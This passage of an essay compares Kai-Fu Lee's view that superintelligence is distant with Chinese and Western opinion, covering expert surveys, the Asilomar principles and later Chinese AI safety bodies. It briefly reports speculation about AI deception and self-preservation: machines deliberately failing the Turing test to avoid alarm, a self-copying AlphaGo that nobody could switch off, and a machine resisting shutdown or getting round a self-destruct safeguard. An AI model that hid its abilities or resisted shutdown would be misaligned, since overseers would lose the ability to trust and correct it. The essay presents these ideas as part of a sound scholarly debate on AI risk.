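In *AI Superpowers* (2018), Lee kept to the argument and added that people might be able to destroy civilization without a superintelligence's help. He told A Plus, a Hong Kong accountancy magazine, that AI could make very accurate decisions, "but only in one domain", and called this limit its Achilles heel.

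By August 2026 he no longer put the limit there. Beijing Daily's *When AI Is Smarter Than Humans, What Can Humans Still Do?* (2026) reported that he said at his book launch at Peking University that AI would have the upper hand in every field with plenty of data. He still thought AI lacked a "right brain", meaning intuitive and creative thinking, and said it could never have produced the iPhone, reusable rockets or ChatGPT on its own. These examples are weak because people made all three before there was an AI that could seriously have tried.

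Lee now advised people to look for work in open-ended settings, such as plumbing or air conditioner repair, because robots lagged behind AI models. His most important suggestion was to move towards work that depends on human relationships, since people would entrust their children or their safety only to another person. This reasoning rests on what people will accept, so it could hold even if machines became better at the work.

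Three months later AI produced a result that bears directly on the book's list. On 20 November 2026, as the newsletter Understanding AI reported that month, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, and it was written in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. The Lean and Mathlib communities, which maintain the language and its mathematics library, certified the proof the next day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein confirmed it with separate computer checks. The writer Zvi Mowshowitz quoted Alpöge's account of guiding the approach until Claude "far outpaced me near the finish line". AI no longer lacks logical deduction, and it is hard to see how anyone could solve such a problem without something like mathematical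 imagination.

Lee could reply that a proof is the kind of closed problem in which he expects AI to win. He would find it harder to explain the range of other work that Claude models can do. On the day of its public release, Claude Fable 5.1 wrote the text of Shanghai Jiao Tong University's (上海交通大学) *Hello, AI* (2026), a fourteen-chapter introduction to AI for students there. The course's lecturer, Zhu Yanmin, reviewed the chapters. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, measures how often AI agents complete real freelance projects, including design and animation, at least as well as a professional. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 in November 2026, it reported a score of 41.3%. That is a large rise in about a year, though professionals still did better on most of the projects.

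The five-second rule has held up worst. The evaluation organization METR measures how long a task a model can complete half the time, based on how long a skilled person would need. In March 2025 this was about an hour. In a 20 November 2026 report, METR put it at up to 27 hours for public models on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. Most of METR's tasks are in software, and a model that succeeds half the time still needs someone to check its work. Even so, 27 hours is more than three working days, while a plumber's quick judgement about a joint is safe from automation for now.

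None of these results shows that a machine has feelings or is aware of itself, so they don't change that part of the list. But the book's answer to Bostrom relied on only one item in the list, reasoning across fields, and by the end of 2026 machines no longer clearly lacked that ability.

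## How the stance compares with Chinese and Western views of the time

Like Lee and Wang Yonggang, most AI researchers who spoke publicly between 2014 and 2018, in China and in the West, thought superintelligence was at least decades away. Many were as impatient with talk of it as Lee was. Researchers agreed much less about whether it would be dangerous and whether anyone should already be working on the danger.

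### How near superintelligence was

Deng Zhidong, a computer scientist at Tsinghua University in Beijing, came closest to the book's position. In a 2016 interview with the journal 科技导报, shortly after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, he divided AI into perceptual, cognitive and creative intelligence. He said deep learning had brought machines close to human level in perception, such as recognizing objects and speech. Researchers were still struggling with cognition and had not started on creativity, by which he meant sudden insight and inspiration. He attributed AlphaGo's win to data from tens of millions of games and did not think it showed that machines would overtake people. He said strong AI was a long way off and nobody needed to fear it. He expected narrow programs to spread through medicine, finance and transport, so he called the new period the age of "weak AI+", after the government's "Internet+"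 policy.

In February of that year, Andrew Ng, then chief scientist at Baidu, had told Fortune that nearly all the money AI made came from supervised learning, in which a program learns from labelled examples to match an input to an output, such as an email to "spam" or "not spam". People learn in many other ways, and Ng thought nobody had yet found the right ideas for getting machines to learn in those ways. This was one reason he called the hype about killer robots and superintelligence overblown. Lee later made essentially the same argument when he claimed that progress would have to wait for new inventions.

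Zhu Songchun, who ran an AI laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, was harsher about the technology but more hopeful about its prospects. In autumn 2017 he compared chatbots to parrots, which repeat phrases without connecting them to the world. His example of real intelligence was a wild crow in a Japanese city that dropped nuts onto a pedestrian crossing, let cars crush them, and waited for the lights to stop the traffic before fetching the pieces. Nobody had trained the crow on millions of examples, and its brain used at most a fifth of a watt. Zhu thought machines had none of this common sense, but the crow showed that a solution existed, so real AI was not necessarily far away. Lee agreed with him about the missing common sense but not about how long it might take to achieve.

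The historian of science Jiang Xiaoyuan was more worried, but he gave no date either. In a 2015 article that 科技导报 reprinted, he admitted that machines were still far from surpassing people, but said that breakthroughs are unpredictable and one might come soon. He argued that no theorem rules out a creation surpassing its maker, and that children are often cleverer than their parents. Li Jie of the University of Cincinnati disagreed in the same article, arguing that software cannot think for itself, so a program can improve only in the area its programmers chose. Chen Zifu, a doctoral student with a background in computing, thought that it could take decades or even a century to understand most of how the brain works. That is a fair estimate for copying the brain, but a machine might reach human ability by another route, as AlphaGo did in Go.

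In the West, Gary Marcus, a New York University professor who also ran an AI company, put the danger many decades off too in *Artificial Intelligence Isn’t a Threat–Yet*. The technology writer Kevin Kelly (2017), in *The AI Cargo Cult*, rejected the idea of a ladder leading up to superintelligence. He argued that intelligence is a bundle of different abilities, so "smarter than humans" has no clear meaning. For example, a squirrel remembers where it put several thousand acorns, and a calculator beats anyone at arithmetic. He also thought that every design involves trade-offs, so no single machine would do everything better than people.

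This is a good objection to drawing intelligence as one line on a chart. It is less reassuring about danger, because a machine would only have to beat people at planning, engineering and persuasion. Kelly's better argument was about speed. Nobody can cure cancer by thinking alone, since experiments on living cells take months or years however clever the experimenter is. He had also asked Ray Kurzweil for evidence that AI was improving exponentially. Kurzweil replied that it improved one level at a time, and that each level took an exponential increase in computing power and complexity. Kelly pointed out that this is almost the opposite of an intelligence explosion.

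### What the surveys found

Oren Etzioni, head of the Allen Institute for AI in Seattle, tried to settle the matter by asking experts. In March 2016 the American AI association AAAI sent an anonymous survey on his behalf to 193 of its fellows, whom it had honoured for long and important contributions to the field. AI Impacts' *Etzioni 2016 survey* gives the details. The only question was when we would achieve superintelligence, in Bostrom's sense of the word. Eighty fellows replied:

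| Answer | Share of replies |
|---|---|
| In the next 10 years | 0% |
| In 10 to 25 years | 7.5% |
| In more than 25 years | 67.5% |
| Never | 25% |

Etzioni treated anything more than 25 years away as beyond the foreseeable future, and concluded that few experts saw AI as a threat to humanity. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied in MIT Technology Review that he had not asked the experts he surveyed about threats. Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years" in the survey. He and Dafoe noted that the same figures would support the headline that 75% of experts thought superintelligence inevitable.

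The survey supports Lee's view that superintelligence was not imminent. But it puts people who expected it in 30 years in the same group as people who expected it in 300, and Lee's case for leaving the problem until later depends on which of them were right.

Katja Grace of AI Impacts and her colleagues published a larger survey in May 2017, the same month as Lee and Wang's book. They had written to all 1,634 researchers with papers at two leading machine-learning conferences in 2015, and 352 replied. The main question was when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers gave a 50% chance of this within 45 years and a 10% chance within nine. When the question was instead when machines would be able to take over every occupation, the answers gave a 50% chance within 122 years. The two questions are nearly the same, so the researchers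 can't have had a very firm idea of the date. Still, a 10% chance within nine years is hard to reconcile with Lee's "hundreds of years, if ever".

### Whether it would be dangerous

Jiang Xiaoyuan called AI and biological engineering the two most dangerous things people were doing. He mainly feared that nobody would notice the danger in time. He used to play a board game against a program that learned from expert games on the internet, and his winning rate fell below 20%. Then he found an old line of play from the Ming dynasty that was missing from the online databases, and his winning rate rose to 70%. A programmer could easily have added a rule telling the program to learn from any opponent who kept beating it. A program that came up with such a rule by itself would frighten Jiang. He suspected that machines planning a revolt would agree to fail the Turing test, in which a machine tries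 to pass for a human, so as not to alarm anyone. He conceded that there was hardly any evidence for all this. His suspicion about the Turing test is close to Bostrom's point that a dangerous machine might behave well while it is weak.

Gu Xianfeng, the computer scientist who wrote 奇点降临, described a more specific mechanism. He suggested that anything that protects itself from harm has a "self", so even a computer virus has a primitive one. If someone programmed AlphaGo to copy itself like a virus and spread it across a network like Bitcoin's, he argued, nobody could switch it off unless every government and private organization in the world shut down the network together.

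The comparison with Bitcoin is weak because that network survives through people who choose to run it in the hope of profit. AlphaGo also needed hundreds of processors to play at full strength, which is a lot for a virus to take over unnoticed. Gu assumed that a person would have to build it, and wondered whether it would be a few evil scientists, a terrorist group or a giant company.

That makes his scenario partly one of misuse, which some sceptics took very seriously. ZDNet's *Stephen Hawking issues familiar warning to China against AI* quotes Luciano Floridi, a philosopher at Oxford like Bostrom, who thought the serious risk was that people would misuse digital technology, "not the appearance of some ultra-intelligence". A Chinese ethics article, *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016), similarly argued that under existing conditions machines could get out of control only in the way that aircraft, dams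 and nuclear power can. It saw the real problem as how to stop a few people from using the technology to damage everyone else's freedom and dignity.

Other philosophers disagreed, including Zhao Tingyang of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, who wrote a long essay that treated superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* summarises Zhao's conditions for safety. People would need practically unlimited energy, so that they would not have to compete with the machine for it. The machine would need a kind of bomb that destroyed it if it tried to change its own program. And the world would need a new political order based on the old Chinese idea of *tianxia*, "all under heaven". The first condition is not enough, since a machine could still compete with people for materials or try to stop them switching it off. The second fails if the machine finds a way round the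 bomb. Zhao also discussed self-driving cars, unemployment, AI weapons and people's growing estrangement from one another, so worrying about superintelligence did not make him neglect the problems Lee wanted people to think about.

### What to do in the meantime

Deng wanted China to build AI with strong government support. He thought China was advancing side by side with the United States for perhaps the first time, and hoped it could use this turning point to overtake. Robin Li of Baidu also called for a bigger national research effort in his April 2017 book. Xing reports that Li wanted to use AI to tackle child trafficking and traffic jams.

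Liu Cixin, China's best-known science-fiction writer, wrote the preface to Li's book. In the part Xing quotes, Liu saw two possibilities: society might adapt successfully, and people's lives would change more than ever before, or it might adapt too slowly, and the world would suffer waves of unemployment and endless conflict. The second possibility does not involve a robot revolt, but it is much darker than Lee and Wang's assurance that unemployment would be less serious than many feared.

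In July 2017 the State Council, China's cabinet, published a national plan to make the country the world's leading centre of AI innovation by 2030. According to *Chinese Perspectives on AI Ethics*, this was the first document in the People's Republic to discuss AI ethics, and it stressed safe, reliable and controlled development. The plan warned that AI could change the structure of employment, disrupt law and social ethics, invade privacy and challenge the norms of international relations. Lee raises much the same concerns. The plan did not include a machine escaping human control among these risks, but it did call for ways to assess and control the safety of AI by 2025.

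Zhou Zhihua, a leading machine-learning researcher at Nanjing University, went further than any of them in a January 2018 essay. He wrote that mainstream research had never aimed at strong AI and that existing techniques would not lead to it. He added that serious researchers should not attempt it even if it were possible, because a conscious machine with abilities beyond ours might threaten humanity. He agreed with Lee about the state of the technology but took the danger seriously enough to want a limit on research.

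Marcus recommended a middle course that Lee could easily have accepted. Because people were already handing control to automated systems in stock trading and driving, he suggested funding research on program verification (proving that a program does what it should) and passing laws on the riskiest uses. Such work would be useful immediately, and some of it might help later with more capable machines.

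The best-known Western statement on priorities came from a conference that the Future of Life Institute held at Asilomar, California, in January 2017. The institute's earlier open letter on making AI systems "do what we want them to do" had attracted more than 8,000 signatures. The conference adopted 23 principles, most of which dealt with matters that also concerned Lee, such as privacy and sharing the wealth that AI creates. Five were about the longer term. In these, the conference called for planning against catastrophic risks in proportion to the expected harm and for strict control of systems that improve themselves. It also advised against strong assumptions about the upper limits of AI, since experts did not agree. If Xing's summary is accurate, Lee and Wang make such an assumption in their chapter on limits.

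Zhu's research shows that the two sides may have differed less in practice than in rhetoric. He complained that a physicist who had worked on black holes in the 1970s and never studied AI, clearly Hawking, was always being brought out to predict the end of humanity. This was an objection to Hawking's credentials, not his argument, and it would not have applied to Russell, who co-wrote the leading AI textbook. Yet Zhu wanted robots to work out what people value from what they do. His laboratory recorded which chairs visitors chose and calculated what makes a seat comfortable. Russell thought that safe AI would have to learn human preferences from behaviour in much the same way.

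Grace and her colleagues also asked researchers about priorities, and 48% wanted society to put more effort into reducing the risks of AI. About 70% said that Russell's argument pointed to at least a moderately important problem, but more than 60% thought it less valuable to work on that problem now than on other problems in AI. Lee's preference for practical concerns was therefore common among researchers, but most did not dismiss the danger as he did.

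### Countries, professions and interests

Opinion was divided within both China and the West. Etzioni and Floridi were as dismissive as Deng, while Jiang and Zhao were as worried as many people in the West. The two groups also overlapped. Ng ran Baidu's AI research from California, Zhu, Gu and Li Jie all worked at American universities, and Lee had trained and made much of his career in the United States.

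In the survey by Grace and her colleagues, the median researcher with a first degree from China expected machines to outdo people at every task in 28 years, while the figure for the United States was 76. A reader of Lee or Deng would have guessed the opposite. By 2017, people in the West who worried about AI had institutes, donors and a small field of research. Those in China had mainly essays and newspaper interviews, and the Chinese government was focused on catching up.

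Profession explains more of the difference in views. In July 2017 the Shanghai newspaper Wenhui Daily held a debate between two humanities scholars, Jiang and Yu Hai, and two natural scientists, Lin Longnian and Wei Hui. Wei said that people seriously underestimated how complex human intelligence is. Most of the AI researchers argued this way, because they knew from their own work what machines could not do, while Jiang and Zhao started from what a more capable machine might do.

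But opinion did not divide neatly by profession. When an engineer asked about the historian Yuval Noah Harari's prediction that inorganic beings would replace organic ones, Yu, the humanities scholar, was reassuring. Wenhui Daily (2017) printed his answer that the prediction made sense only if machines became conscious, and that people would never let their own creation destroy them. Gu and Russell were computer scientists, and Slate Star Codex's *AI Researchers On AI Risk* lists many other prominent researchers who had spoken of extreme risks or a near singularity.

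Interests also matter, especially on the question of what to do now. Lee invested in AI companies, Li ran one, Ng worked for Li, and Deng was asking for state support while he developed driverless cars. All of them had reason to prefer a public excited about AI to one afraid of it. Seth Baum, an American researcher on catastrophic risks, suggested in "Superintelligence Skepticism as a Political Tool" (2018) that companies might one day encourage doubts about superintelligence to avoid regulation, but he thought most of the scepticism so far was honest.

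That seems fair to Lee. An investor who only wanted to keep people calm would hardly have told them that AI would take half of their jobs. People who warned about AI also had interests, since Musk helped to found an AI laboratory while giving his warnings, and safety researchers depend on donors who take the danger seriously. Lee's investments may help to explain why he gave so little attention to Bostrom's argument, but many researchers without such investments also believed that superintelligence was distant.

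### Chinese discussion by 2025

Extreme risks have since become a more official concern in China. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #19* (2025) reports that one of the country's seven highest officials warned against unrestrained competition in AI at Davos in January 2025. The next month, leading Chinese institutions launched the China AI Safety and Development Association at a summit in France as a counterpart to other countries' AI safety institutes. Slides by Concordia AI show Chinese researchers paying more attention to whether models seek power or could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. But the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace (2025) found that the association mostly represents China abroad and advises the government, and does not appear set up to test advanced models itself. Baidu, DeepSeek, Alibaba and other companies signed a safety pledge in December 2024,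 but China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) cautions against assuming that the companies mean the same thing by safety as Western researchers do. The Chinese word in the pledge, 安全, covers both safety and security.
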